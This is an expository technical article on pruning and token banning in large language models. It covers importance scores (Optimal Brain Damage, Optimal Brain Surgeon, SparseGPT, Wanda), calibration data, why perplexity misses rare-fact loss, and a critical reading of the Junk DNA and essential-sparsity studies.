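# What large language models lose when weights are pruned or tokens are banned

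## What is removed and how its importance is judged

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It makes these predictions using billions of learned numbers, called weights, which take a lot of memory and computation to run. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that a model with 175 billion weights needs at least 320 gigabytes of storage, and therefore at least five large data-centre graphics processors. Pruning reduces these demands by permanently removing parts of a trained network, usually by setting weights to zero or deleting whole components. Frantar and Alistarh found that they could remove more than 100 billion of the 175 billion weights with little change in the scores they checked.

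Such a result may mean that the deleted weights carried very little, or that they carried abilities the usual tests do not cover. A related experiment, the token ban, leaves every weight in place and forbids certain outputs, but it raises the same question about side effects.

Test scores alone are rarely enough to tell what a model has lost. When a score falls, the intervention may have destroyed an ability, damaged it, or left it intact inthe network but unable to reach the output, as when a model works out the right answer but keeps generating text without giving it. A model can also lose an ability without its score falling, if the test doesn't measure that ability.

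### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, the layers above a removed layer still receive a vector of roughly the usual form.

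Inside a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head adds a weighted average of information from earlier tokens to the stream at the current token. The feed-forward block, which contains thousands of neurons, then works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. Some models have several feed-forward blocks per layer, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

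After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix and obtains a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program that runs the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation.

Most of the computation in attention heads and feed-forward blocks is matrix multiplication. A linear layer takes an input vector x and computes y = Wx, where the weight Wᵢⱼ sets how strongly input j counts towards output i. Such matrices held around 99% of the weights in the LLaMA models that Sun, Liu and colleagues pruned in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). Most of the literature on importance is therefore about how to judge a single matrix entry.

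### Kinds of pruning, and the token ban

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix. The share of weights at zero is called the sparsity. Because this method can remove any weight, it tends to do the least harm at a given sparsity, but scattered zeros are hard for hardware to exploit.

N:M pruning divides each row of a matrix into groups of M consecutive weights and allows only N weights in each group to be non-zero. (Some authors use N for the number of zeros instead, which is the same number in the common 2:4 and 4:8 patterns.) NVIDIA's processors have circuits for the 2:4 pattern, and Sun and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times for the matrix multiplications and 1.24 times for LLaMA-7B as a whole, from 312 to 251 milliseconds. The drawback is that, under 2:4, a group with three important weights must still lose one of them.

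Structured pruning removes whole units: neurons, attention heads, layers or experts. This leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any machine. But it is much less selective than pruning individual weights, because removing a unit removes every weight in it. Frantar and Alistarh cite the image-recognition network ResNet50, where current methods easily prune 90% of individual weights but struggle to remove half the columns without loss, even with extensive retraining.

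A token ban leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model generates, the program running it lowers the logits of chosen tokens so that their probability is zero or nearly zero. Given the same preceding text, every head and neuron computes exactly what it did before, and lifting the ban restores the model's original behavior. But each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so banning one word can change all the text that follows. A ban can therefore keep an ability from appearing in the output, while pruning can also remove the ability from the weights.

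### Importance scores

Pruning methods decide what to delete by giving each weight or unit an importance score. The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, |w|, which requires no data. The assumption is that removing a weight near zero changes the model little.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, argued around 1990 for a different starting point. They defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the training error when someone deletes it. Measuring this directly would mean one full evaluation of the network per weight, so they estimated it. Write E for the error, gᵢ for its slope with respect to weight uᵢ, and hᵢⱼ for its second derivatives. A small change δu in the weights then changes the error by

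δE = Σᵢ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

Three approximations shorten this. If training has converged, the network sits at a minimum, the slopes are zero and the first sum vanishes. If the error surface is close to quadratic, the higher-order terms vanish too. The third approximation is the most drastic: it drops the cross terms hᵢⱼ, which amounts to assuming that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone. Deleting a weight means δu = −u, and what remains is the score

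½ hᵢᵢuᵢ²

Here h is a curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. E can also be the average loss over a broad sample of text, in which case h is a curvature for that whole population of inputs. A small weight can be more important than a large one if its curvature is sufficiently higher.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network for reading handwritten digits, with 2,578 free parameters. Deleting parameters by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted error, which is the sum of the individual saliencies, matched the actual error up to about 800 deletions, or roughly 30% of the parameters. After that, the actual error rose faster than predicted.

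Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, put the cross terms back. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, asks what deleting weight q costs if all the other weights may shift to make up for it. With H for the full matrix of second derivatives, the answer is

w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

and the same calculation gives the best adjustment for the surviving weights. In every problem they examined, the cross terms were far from negligible. Their smallest demonstration was a network of nine weights that had learned the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning deleted one weight and Optimal Brain Damage another, and in both cases no amount of further training brought the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a third weight, adjusted the remaining eight and kept the function perfectly.

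The obstacle is size. H has one entry for every pair of weights, about 6.5 million for the digit network and around 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with seven billion weights. Frantar and Alistarh got around this by giving up on the error of the whole model. SparseGPT treats each linear layer separately and looks for a mask M of zeros and ones, together with new weights Ŵ, that keep the layer's output as close as possible to what it was:

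minimise ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

X holds the inputs that reach the layer when the model reads a sample of text, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The matrix of second derivatives of this objective, H, is XXᵀ up to a constant. It depends only on the inputs, so all rows of W can share it. The score for a weight becomes Wᵢⱼ² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, which is the Optimal Brain Surgeon score applied to a much smaller problem. SparseGPT works through W column by column, and when it deletes a weight, it adjusts the weights to the right in the same row to compensate. Pruning a model with 175 billion weights takes about four hours on one processor. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) still uses this layer-wise objective to state the pruning problem for models that write out long chains of reasoning.

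Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, is simpler still. Its score is

|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

the size of the weight times the norm of its input, that is, the square root of the summed squares of input j over all the sample tokens. If someone deletes only this weight, output i changes by Wᵢⱼxⱼ on each token, and the score is exactly the length of that change. It is also what remains of SparseGPT's score when the inputs are uncorrelated: XXᵀ is then diagonal, and the score reduces to the square of Wanda's. Wanda ranks weights only against others that feed the same output, and it leaves the survivors as they were.

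A small weight can affect a layer's output more than a large one if its input is large enough. For example, one weight might be 0.5 with an input of norm 0.1, and another 0.1 with an input of norm 10. Magnitude pruning compares 0.5 with 0.1 and deletes the second weight. Wanda compares 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 with 0.1 × 10 = 1 and deletes the first. These products measure how much each deletion changes the layer's output, so magnitude pruning makes the deletion that changes it twenty times more. Gaps of about this size between inputs occur in practice. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that in models above roughly six billion weights, a few features of the hidden state are about 100 times larger than typical values, and that zeroing them badly degrades the model.

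The reported perplexity of the unpruned LLaMA-7B is 5.68 on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, and lower is better.

| Method | 50% unstructured | 4:8 | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 16.84 | 42.13 |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 8.61 | 11.00 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 8.57 | 11.53 |

All three columns show results with half the weights removed. With SparseGPT and Wanda, the damage grows as the pattern gets stricter, so some of it comes from the pattern rather than the choice of score. Magnitude pruning did far worse on the OPT family of models. At 50% sparsity, it raised the largest model's perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000, while SparseGPT gave 8.21.

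Much of magnitude pruning's failure seems to come from comparing weights whose inputs differ in scale. When Sun and colleagues used magnitude to compare only weights that share an input, the perplexity of the pruned LLaMA-7B fell from 17.29 to 8.86. Weights in such a group have the same input norm, and all three scores rank them in the same order.

### Calibration data

SparseGPT and Wanda both need the matrix X, which comes from calibration data, a sample of text on which the method measures importance. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in total, from C4, a collection of web pages, and many later papers have done the same. This sample is small for judging billions of weights, but it is more than enough for some purposes. LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda had a perplexity of 7.66 when a single segment was used, against 7.26 with the usual 128.

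But perplexity on encyclopedia text can miss the effects of a poor choice of calibration text. In *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) compared calibration sets and found that the compressed models' performance on actual tasks varied substantially. (Quantization, the other common way to compress a model, stores every weight at lower precision and deletes none.) In a follow-up, *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) warned that unrepresentative calibration examples can harm the model. They had the model generate its own calibration text, which often worked better than real data.

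The language of the calibration text affects how well a pruned model predicts text in a given language. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues used Wanda to prune an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to 50% sparsity, calibrating with each of seven languages in turn. Perplexity on Arabic rose from 13.7 before pruning to 30.1 with Arabic calibration text and 44.5 with English. On Swahili, it rose from 11.6 to 28.7 with Swahili calibration text and 42.1 with English. Yet calibrating in the target language did not reliably improve scores on tasks such as question answering in that language. Kurz and colleagues conclude that these pruning methods preserve dominant features, such as those specific to a language, but lose subtler ones needed for knowledge and reasoning in any language.

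Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, ran a similar comparison with financial tasks. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, pruning with generic calibration text cut accuracy on numerical questions by over 40 points. Switching to another generic text made no consistent difference. Calibrating on a mixture of financial task examples of the same total length recovered a large part of the loss without retraining. The examples came from the training sets of the same benchmarks and had the same format, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the financial content and how much from the format. With Wanda, though, the calibration text can only change which weights the method deletes, so some of the weights it discarded as unimportant under encyclopedia text evidently contributed to accuracy on the numerical questions.

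### Perplexity and rare events

For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) glosses it as the effective number of choices the model has at each token, so a perplexity of 10 is the uncertainty of a fair draw among ten tokens. It needs no labelled answers and takes minutes to compute, which explains much of its popularity. Frantar and Alistarh call it "a very sensitive metric", and for gross damage it plainly is. No one needs further tests on a model whose perplexity has gone from 8 to 43,000.

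Perplexity is an average, so severe damage to rare tokens barely changes it. Suppose a weight matters only on one token in 10,000, perhaps the last word of some obscure fact, and deleting it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. A nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm, and a rise of 5 nats cuts the probability of the right token by a factor of about 150. The model is now useless for that fact, but its average loss rises by only 5/10,000 = 0.0005, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10 × e^0.0005, or about 10.005. Wanda raises LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26, which the field regards as a good result. That is an average rise of 0.25 nats per token, about 490 times the rise from losing the obscure fact.

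Gains can also offset losses. SparseGPT slightly improved the largest OPT model's perplexity, by 0.017 nats per token, which is enough to offset the loss of more than thirty such facts. Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean that the pruned model's probability distribution stays close to the original's, although this is a common reading and *POP* (2026), a pruning paper, adopts it. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that perplexity depends only on the average log-probability of the correct tokens, so symmetric random noise on those log-probabilities leaves it unchanged while the model's writing gets worse. The paper recommends also reporting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one at each token. This divergence is never negative, so a shift at one token cannot offset a shift at another.

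*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average of this kind can hide an error completely. The proof concerns a model that copies arbitrarily long strings of 0s correctly and with near certainty. If the last bit of the input is changed to a 1, the model's outputs on the original and changed strings become more similar as the strings get longer, because of the continuity of transformers. At some length, the model copies the final 1 as a 0. Only one of the N positions is wrong, the loss at that position has an upper bound, and the log-perplexity of the miscopied string tends to zero as N grows. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, with some noise. The theorem covers unpruned models and an artificial task, so it does not establish how often pruning produces such errors, but it does show that low perplexity cannot guarantee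 their absence.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a finding by Fang and colleagues that suggests the problem is not limited to unusual cases. They found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text are key tokens. Perplexity on those tokens alone correlated with task performance at about −0.96, while perplexity on the other 91% hardly correlated with it. If that holds for pruned models, an ordinary perplexity score mostly measures tokens that do not matter for the task.

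The evidence from compressed models supports the same conclusion, though less uniformly. *Compressing LLMs* (2023) found no significant change in perplexity up to 45–60% sparsity and calls this a complete failure to capture subtle changes in ability. Ye and colleagues found that ranking compressed models by perplexity gave the right order for classification tasks but the wrong one for numerical questions. The model they pruned with Wanda kept much of its skill at classification while its numerical answers largely collapsed, a difference that no single score could have shown. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models could still write rare words fluently after aggressive quantization had made them lose the definitions. Perplexity did rise along with this loss, but the size of the rise did not show how much knowledge was gone. A large rise in perplexity is therefore good evidence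 of damage, but a small one is a poor guide to any particular ability.

### Three meanings of "low-signal"

People who prune models describe what they delete as redundant, unimportant or low in signal. These words can mean that a weight is close to zero, that some method gave it a low score, or that removing it changed no tested behaviour. Only the last of these describes what the model does, and it doesn't cover behaviour that wasn't tested.

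Removing a small weight can do serious damage. In the worked example, the smaller weight had twenty times the effect of the larger one on the layer's output, and in the XOR network, choosing what to delete by magnitude caused damage that could not be repaired. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) go further and claim that the small weights of language models hold knowledge that difficult tasks depend on.

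A low score is better evidence than small size that a weight is unimportant, but it describes only one layer's output on one sample of text. Wanda gives low scores to weights whose inputs are rarely active. An input that is active at strength 1 on all 262,144 calibration tokens has a norm of √262,144 = 512. One that is active at the same strength on one token in 10,000 is active about 26 times and has a norm of about 5.1. Two weights of equal size on these inputs get scores that differ by a factor of about 100, even if the rare input determines the answer whenever it is active. If an input is active on only one token in a million, the calibration text probably contains no instance of it, in which case the weight scores zero. Deleting that weight also hardly changes perplexity, for the reasons above, so the usual check doesn't reveal the loss.

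A second reason that deleting low-scoring weights can do harm is that their scores do not simply add up. Suppose a model has to name the capital of a country, and two weights in different layers each add 10 to the logit of the right token. The only other likely token has a logit of 5. With both weights in place, the right token leads by 15. If either one is deleted, it still leads by 5, and the loss is only 0.0067 nats. If both are deleted, it trails by 5, so the model gives the wrong answer and the loss is 5.007 nats. Adding the losses from the two single deletions would predict a loss of 0.013 nats.

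Optimal Brain Damage makes this assumption when it drops the cross terms, and the example also breaks its assumption that the error is quadratic. The paper attributes the gap between predicted and actual error in its digit network, which opened once 30% of the parameters were gone, to the failure of these two assumptions. When SparseGPT deletes one of two duplicate weights in the same row of a matrix, it shifts the deleted weight's contribution onto the other and then scores that weight on its own, which guards against deleting both. Wanda doesn't make this adjustment and gives equal weights in the same row identical scores if their inputs are identical, so it usually keeps both or deletes both. Neither method guards against deleting both duplicates when they are in different layers, because each layer is pruned to preserve only its own output.

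Ablation, which means switching off a component to see what changes, has the same weakness when researchers test one component at a time. If two components do the same job, switching off either one will seem harmless. Testing pairs would reveal the duplicates, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads, and these tests would still miss a function with three copies.

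## Experiments that remove small weights step by step

Researchers can study what small weights do by deleting weights, smallest first, and checking which tasks fail. Yin and colleagues did this with several models and were the first to state directly that small weights hold information needed for hard tasks. They called this the Junk DNA hypothesis, after the roughly 98% of the human genome that does not code for proteins. Biologists used to call this DNA junk, until they found that some of it regulates how cells work.

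The hypothesis is that the harder a task is, the fewer small weights a model can lose before its score on that task drops, and that fine-tuning (training the pruned model further on the task) doesn't make up for the loss.

### Six versions of difficulty

There is no agreed measure of task difficulty, so the study used six. Four compare easier and harder versions of the same task, and two compare different tasks.

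| What makes the task harder | Test | Model | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less data for fine-tuning | GLUE | RoBERTa-Base | 6 |
| More answer options, from two to four | MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 3 |
| A longer passage around the answer, or no passage | TriviaQA | Vicuna-7B | 5 |
| Fewer worked examples in the prompt, from five to none | MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 4 |
| A wider gap between human and model scores | PIQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA | Vicuna-13B | 3 |
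| Writing the answer instead of choosing it | FreebaseQA against MMLU | Vicuna-7B | 2 |

RoBERTa is an older model for classifying text, and Vicuna is a chat model built on LLaMA. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. TriviaQA and FreebaseQA are sets of trivia questions. PIQA, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science.

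Yin and colleagues report every result as a relative drop, the change in score divided by the original score. On the easier versions, removing about 10–15% of the models' weights did little harm. Removing 14% of Vicuna-7B's weights didn't lower its MMLU score when the prompt included five worked examples, but did when it included none. In all six settings, scores fell more on the harder versions.

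The pattern also appeared when SparseGPT or Wanda chose the weights, although these methods mostly improved results on the easier versions. The pattern therefore holds for weights with low importance scores as well as small weights, which makes it less likely that size is what matters.

### The comparison with quantization

The study repeated two of the settings with quantization, which deletes no weights. An appendix adds low-rank compression, which replaces each matrix with an approximation built from its strongest components. For each difficulty level, the study used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how consistently the score fell as compression increased. Here, a value of 1 means that every further step of compression lowered the score.

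| Version of the task | Pruning | Quantization | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage (hardest) | 0.996 | 0.799 | 0.899 |
| Full passage | 0.996 | 0.794 | 0.942 |
| 60% of the passage | 0.975 | 0.399 | 0.905 |
| 20% of the passage | 0.987 | 0.316 | 0.912 |
| Four options (hardest) | 0.979 | 0.872 | 0.956 |
| Three options | 1.0 | 0.799 | 0.956 |
| Two options | 1.0 | 0.666 | 0.933 |

These correlations can't support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that pruning separates hard tasks from easy ones and that quantization doesn't do so convincingly. Each correlation describes one level of difficulty, and a value near 1 means only that the score fell steadily at that level, even if it fell very little. Pruning gets values near 1 on the easiest versions too, while the correlation for quantization rises with difficulty, from 0.316 to 0.799 in one setting and from 0.666 to 0.872 in the other.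 The slopes, which measure how fast the score falls, are better evidence for the hypothesis. They reportedly get steeper under pruning as the task gets harder.

The correlations for quantization may be low simply because some degree of quantization slightly improved the scores, and where scores barely move, a rank correlation mostly ranks noise. The low-rank results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The low-rank method doesn't pick out small weights, yet its correlations are close to those of pruning, as noted in the study. Scores probably decline steadily whenever someone removes information from a model in small steps.

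### Four ways to fine-tune

To test whether the loss is irreversible, the study fine-tuned RoBERTa in four ways:

- the full model, with every weight free to change
- the full model, with the small weights frozen at their pre-trained values
- the pruned model, with the deleted weights kept at zero
- the pruned model, with the deleted weights free to grow back

The two versions that kept the pre-trained values did better than the two that lost them. Freezing 90% of the weights did not reduce the model's performance on sentiment classification and two other easy tasks, and freezing up to 70% caused no visible loss on harder ones.

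The strongest evidence in the study is that the fourth model does worse than the first even though both have the same number of trainable weights. A shortage of trainable weights therefore can't explain the difference. The fourth model lacks the values that pre-training gave to its small weights, and those values evidently matter.

But "irreversible" is too strong for this result. The fine-tuning data covered only the task, while the deleted values came from pre-training on a large body of general text. If those values held general knowledge, there is no reason to expect a few thousand labelled sentences to restore it. Later recovery work trains pruned models on broader data. The study also never deleted large or random weights and then retrained them, so even if the loss is permanent, the study doesn't show that it is specific to small weights.

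In an appendix, the study looks for the cause in the shape of the loss surface. It mixes the weights of the fine-tuned full model and the fine-tuned pruned model in varying proportions and measures the loss of each mixture. On easy tasks the loss stays nearly flat, but on hard ones it rises between the two models, which suggests that pruning has moved the model into a different valley. The text lists RTE, a test of logical inference, among the easy tasks, although the study rates it the harder task of its pair (9.94 against −3.51). This may be a slip, but it leaves half of the comparison unclear.

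### Does any damage hit hard tasks first?

Suppose pruning simply adds noise to a model's outputs. The right answer might lead the runner-up by 3 logits on an easy question and by 0.5 on a hard one. If the noise shifts this lead by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, it overturns the right answer about 0.1% of the time on the easy question and about 31% of the time on the hard one. The hard question would fail first whichever weights caused the noise. This explanation also predicts the Junk DNA results.

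Relative drops can also mislead because a model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. Suppose pruning lowers the score on a four-option test from 50% to 45%, and on a two-option test from 70% to 65%. The relative drops are 10% and about 7%, so the loss seems larger on the four-option test. But guessing alone would give 25% on the first test and 50% on the second. After subtracting these chance scores, the loss is larger on the two-option test, at 5 of 20 points (25%), compared with 5 of 25 points (20%) on the four-option test.

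The option-count setting could produce its result even if pruning did the same damage in each case. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, and pruning removes a fifth of what it knows, its score with four options falls from 70% to 61%, a relative drop of 13%. With two options, its score falls from 80% to 74%, a relative drop of 7.5%. If it has to write the answers and can't guess any correctly, its score falls from 60% to 48%, a relative drop of 20%. The same loss of knowledge causes a larger relative drop when lucky guesses are less likely, which matches the results in two of the six settings.

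Correcting for chance doesn't always count against the hypothesis. Vicuna-13B scored 78.35% on PIQA, 59.68% on HellaSwag and 36.40% on OpenBookQA, which the study ranks from easy to hard. A loss of five points on each would be 18%, 14% and 44% of the score above chance. OpenBookQA would still have the largest relative loss, by a wider margin than without the correction, but PIQA would now lose more than HellaSwag. The OpenBookQA figure would also be very noisy, because a score of 36.4% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, a fifth of the model's 11.4-point lead over guessing.

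*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from several small models, which kept 57–87% of their raw scores on knowledge and safety tests. After correction for chance, knowledge retention ranged from −5% for a Llama model to 68% for SmolLM2. The unpruned Llama scored only 7 points above chance on MMLU, so its retention figure is weak evidence of how much knowledge it lost.

Controls could decide between the two accounts. Randomly deleting the same number of weights would be a poor control, because equally sparse models can be very unequally damaged. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) removed half of the feed-forward channels from OLMo-2-7B, which raised its perplexity from 6 to about 15 when the channels were chosen by Wanda's score, 134 when chosen by magnitude and over 1,000 when chosen at random. We would learn nothing about small weights by comparing hard and easy tasks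 across models in such different states.

Some recent papers use a finer control that deletes random weights of similar magnitude to the targeted ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sorts the weights of each matrix into ten bins by magnitude and deletes as many random weights from each bin as the targeted deletion did. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a control of this type had almost no effect, while the targeted deletion sharply reduced harmful answers. This is good evidence that it matters which weights of a given magnitude are deleted. The control can't show whether magnitude itself matters, because it holds magnitude fixed.

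To test the Junk DNA hypothesis, an experiment would have to remove weights of different sizes while doing the same overall damage to the model. One copy of the model would lose its smallest weights until its perplexity rose from, say, 6 to 7. A second would lose random weights, and a third its largest ones, until each reached the same perplexity. If small weights specifically serve hard tasks, the first copy should do worse than the others on hard tasks and no worse on easy ones. If all three show the same gap between hard and easy tasks, the gap comes from damage in general. Yin and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

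Perplexity may not be a good enough measure for matching the three copies. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned GPT-2 and tested whether it could tell which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. With 30% of its neurons pruned by magnitude, the model picked the right name only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet its perplexity of 74.6 suggested less damage than the 140.1 of a model that had lost attention heads at random. Matching the copies on an easy task's score as well would be safer.

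The study shows that small weights aren't useless and that their pre-trained values help, but it doesn't establish that these weights matter especially for hard tasks.

### Recalling facts and reading the prompt

The damage from pruning may also depend on how much a task relies on recall, rather than on how hard it is. The hardest version of the TriviaQA task provides no passage, so the model has to recall the fact from its weights. The harder FreebaseQA task also depends on recall. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) separated recall from the use of information in the prompt and found that pruning damages recall much sooner.

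They used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models, each with 13 to 33 billion weights, in steps of 10%. For each task, they looked for the highest sparsity that kept average accuracy within 5% of the original in relative terms.

| Task | What the model has to do | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | Recall a fact | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Recall a fact | 40% |
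| TriviaQA, with passage | Find the answer in the passage, or recall it | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, with passage | Find the answer in the passage, or recall it | 60% |
| DisentQA | Give the passage's made-up answer in place of the true one | 70% |
| Linear classifier | Learn a rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Two-layer neural network | Learn a rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Decision tree | Learn a rule from 32 examples | 70% |

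A model that answers a normal question about a passage may have known the answer already. DisentQA avoids this problem by using made-up answers that appear only in the passage. Pruning OPT-30B even raised its accuracy on this test by 9.7%. Perhaps the pruned model's weaker memory interfered less with its reading of the passage, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Perplexity barely reflected the loss of facts. At 40% sparsity, which is past the limit for TriviaQA without a passage, OPT-30B's perplexity had risen only from 10.9 to 11.1.

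The rule-learning results need the same correction for chance. Two of those tasks have two possible labels, so guessing scores 50%. If a model starts at 75%, a relative drop of 5% removes 3.75 of its 25 points above chance, or 15%. On TriviaQA, where guessing scores almost nothing, the same relative drop removes about 5% of the score above chance. Jin and colleagues also tried a harder classification task, with eight numbers per example instead of four, and the sparsity limit rose to 80%. At that sparsity, LLaMA-13B's perplexity had risen from 6.6 to 59.9. It seems more likely that the original score was too close to chance to fall by 5% than that a model in that state learns rules as well as before.

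The tests with passages don't have this weakness, because the model has to write the exact answer, and they alone are enough to establish the gap. The gap also appeared with Wanda pruning, where the limits were 30% for recall, 40% with a passage and 50% for the linear classifier. With the Pythia models, the limits were 20%, 30% and 50%. So the 60–70% figure for in-context learning depends on the method and the model, but the order was the same in all three experiments.

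Jin and colleagues then compared OPT models of different sizes that Meta had trained separately. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions without a passage. On questions with a passage, a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% of the 30-billion-weight model. The smaller models had not been pruned, so these results suggest that recall depends on how many weights a model has. This is the best evidence against a special role for small weights. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of weights needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while a fairly small set of weights can handle learning from examples in the prompt.

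They also pruned the attention layers and feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-13B separately. The two mattered about equally for rule learning. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced recall accuracy 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. That fits the common view that feed-forward blocks store facts, but in this model they hold about twice as many weights as the attention layers, so the deletion was also about twice as large.

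Some of the facts that pruned models fail to recall in these tests may still be in the network but no longer reach the output. Jin and colleagues had the model write its most probable token at each step and counted only exact matches. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a model that, asked when the Azores were discovered, answered "Around 1427" before pruning and "the 15th century" afterwards, which is also true but less precise. After pruning, the first token of the original answer still ranked third among all tokens, and the model still chose the right date from a list.

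### Essential sparsity

Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) are much more optimistic about deleting small weights in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the Junk DNA study, so the two papers are more like different interpretations of similar experiments than a dispute between rival groups.

Essential sparsity is the point beyond which deleting more weights pushes a model's performance on a task more than 1% below the original. Jaiswal and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in one go and fine-tuned what remained. They found that 30–50% of the weights in language models such as BERT and OPT, and in several image models, could be removed without a significant drop in performance. Performance fell sharply past the essential sparsity point. Removing 21.5% of BERT's weights caused no drop on any of the tasks they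 tried. In OPT-1.3B, about 40% of the weights, or more than 500 million, could be removed.

Using more compute to choose which weights to delete didn't help below 50% sparsity. Jaiswal and colleagues compared their deletions with those of the lottery ticket method, which trains the model on a task, deletes the smallest weights, resets the others to their pre-trained values and repeats. Models pruned either way did equally well after fine-tuning, and their patterns of zeros had a cosine similarity above 96%. But even two random patterns that each delete 10% of the weights have a similarity of about 90%, because they keep mostly the same weights.

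The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the turning point depends on the task, and that on RTE it came at about 60% for BERT but 40% for OPT-1.3B, which has around ten times as many weights. They also fine-tuned nearly all of their models after pruning, so most of their results show that the remaining weights are a good starting point for learning a task, not that the model still has everything it knew. The exception was Vicuna-7B, which they tested on MMLU without fine-tuning. It also lost a large share of its weights without a significant drop in its score. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so it doesn't test whether Vicuna could still give the answers without seeing the options.

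### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these findings to newer models, though none of it repeats the Junk DNA experiment with the missing controls. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models, including Llama 3 and Phi-3, by 10% to 90% and fitted a simple formula to the scores:

score after pruning = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

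Here r is the share of weights pruned, α sets how fast the score falls, and P₀ corrects the starting point. The paper reports an α of 0.22 for what it calls reasoning and 2.42 for question answering. With half the weights pruned, the formula predicts that the reasoning score falls to 82% of its original value and the question-answering score to 27%.

The reasoning tests are all multiple-choice, however, and guessing would earn about 35% on average. Llama 3.1 8B starts at 69% on them, and the formula predicts 56% after half of the model is removed. By that prediction, the model keeps 63% of its original margin above chance, so the gap between the two abilities shrinks but remains large. The only question-answering test is CoQA, which supplies a passage and asks for written answers. According to Jin and colleagues' account, this should be one of the more robust abilities, but here it is the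 most fragile. The pruning method may explain the difference, since the formula pools the deletion of single weights with the removal of whole layers and columns. Alternatively, pruned models may have trouble writing answers, with or without a passage.

Newer results on instruction following conflict. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) narrowed the feed-forward blocks of two small Llama 3.2 models. The models' scores on arithmetic word problems and text prediction collapsed, but their scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose to 132% and 141% of the original. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) also removed whole structures, but found that instruction following degraded fastest.

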